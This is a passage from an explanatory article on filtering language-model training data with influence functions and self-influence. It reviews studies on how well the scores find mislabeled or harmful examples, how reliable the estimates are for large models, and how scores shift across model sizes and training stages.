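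This is strong evidence that perplexity and influence measure different things. It is weaker evidence against perplexity filtering, because the researchers did not train a model on files chosen by perplexity. As in the pretraining experiments on web text, the files also came from a cleaned collection, where garbled text is less common at high perplexity than in a generator's raw output.

### Self-influence

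Some filters avoid the validation set by scoring each example against itself. Self-influence is g · (H⁻¹ × g), which estimates how much worse the model would predict an example if that example were missing from its training data. A high value means the rest of the data does not support the example, so the model has to memorise it. Mislabeled examples should have high values, but so should rare and difficult ones. In the two-parameter case with the identity Hessian, self-influence is 2 for the harmful example (−1, 1) and 13 for the helpful example (−3, −2).

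Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, found no percentile of this ranking that was reliably worth removing. On Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of translated web text, removing the 90 percent of examples with the highest self-influence raised a translation model's score from 21.4 to 30.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On cleaner data, removing 10 percent with the same kind of filter lowered the share of exactly right answers from 59.1 to 58.5 percent on Natural Questions and from 78.1 to 74.6 percent on TriviaQA.

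The ranking also missed real errors. Of the 205 Natural Questions examples that experts had checked, none with wrong labels ranked in the top 20 percent by self-influence. When the researchers instead shuffled the labels of a random tenth of the data, 94 percent of the shuffled examples ranked in the top 30 percent. People's mistakes are often more plausible than shuffled labels, which have nothing in common with the labels around them.

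Generated mistakes are likely to show the same pattern as people's mistakes, but more strongly. In the earlier example of Palau's capital, the nine wrong answers reinforce one another, so each has low self-influence. The one correct answer has the highest self-influence, so the filter removes it first. Self-influence therefore shares perplexity's main weakness on synthetic data.

Bejan and colleagues divided the ranking into bins and used an algorithm to choose which bin to train on at each step, according to how much the model was learning. This scored 31.4 on Paracrawl, against 30.5 for the best fixed cutoff, and 59.7 percent on Natural Questions, slightly above training on all the data. Unlike a filter, which discards examples permanently, this method can return to a bin that has become useful.

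### How far to trust the estimates

The derivation assumes a model at a minimum of its training loss, a small change in its data, and an accurate Hessian. Large language models meet none of these conditions exactly. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the scores on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in the inverse-Hessian product and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

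Influence scores estimate how an already trained model would change if it were adjusted to a new weight on one example while staying close to its current predictions, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. This adjustment's result is called the proximal Bregman response. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which applied the method to language models with 810 million or more parameters, checked its estimates against this response. An estimate can match the response well and still be a poor guide to a full training run.

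Tests that retrain models are therefore more relevant to filtering. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed to validate its scores. The paper warns that the scores may still not predict the size of a removal's effect. They may also miss redundancy, where removing one sentence changes nothing because similar ones remain, and only removing the whole group has a measurable effect. Synthetic sets often contain many near-copies, so a filter that scores examples one at a time can miss a harmful group. Removing near-duplicates before scoring would reduce this problem.

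In the most recent test, *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with up to 5.6 billion training tokens, and compared three ways of approximating the Hessian. They checked whether high-scoring examples had properties relevant to a given output, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact. On average they did, but the examples did not always contain the property itself, and the results varied between grammar and facts. This supports using the scores to compare groups of examples, but calls for caution about any single one.

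Scores also transfer imperfectly between models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that influence patterns varied significantly with model size, and its researchers were unsure whether their conclusions held for the larger assistant model that had prompted the study. Bejan and colleagues got similar self-influence rankings when they retrained a model with a different random seed and batch size, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. The correlation fell to between 0.43 and 0.63 when they moved from a model with 220 million parameters to one with 770 million. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites a more encouraging 2025 finding that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways.

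Training a small model to predict the scores has not solved the problem. Xing and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 20,000 measured scores and used it to choose the larger model's training code. Its predictions had a rank correlation of at most 0.16 with measured scores, and training on 80,000 scores did not improve this. The larger model did not perform significantly better when trained on the chosen code than when trained on a random selection.

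The scores also change during training. In the same study, scores at 100 billion tokens of training had a rank correlation of 0.26 with scores at 20 billion and 0.69 with scores at 80 billion. Files with extreme scores were more consistent than the rest, and harmful files were more consistent than helpful ones. A developer who has enough compute for influence scores should therefore calculate them with the target model, after some initial training, and reject only the most harmful files.
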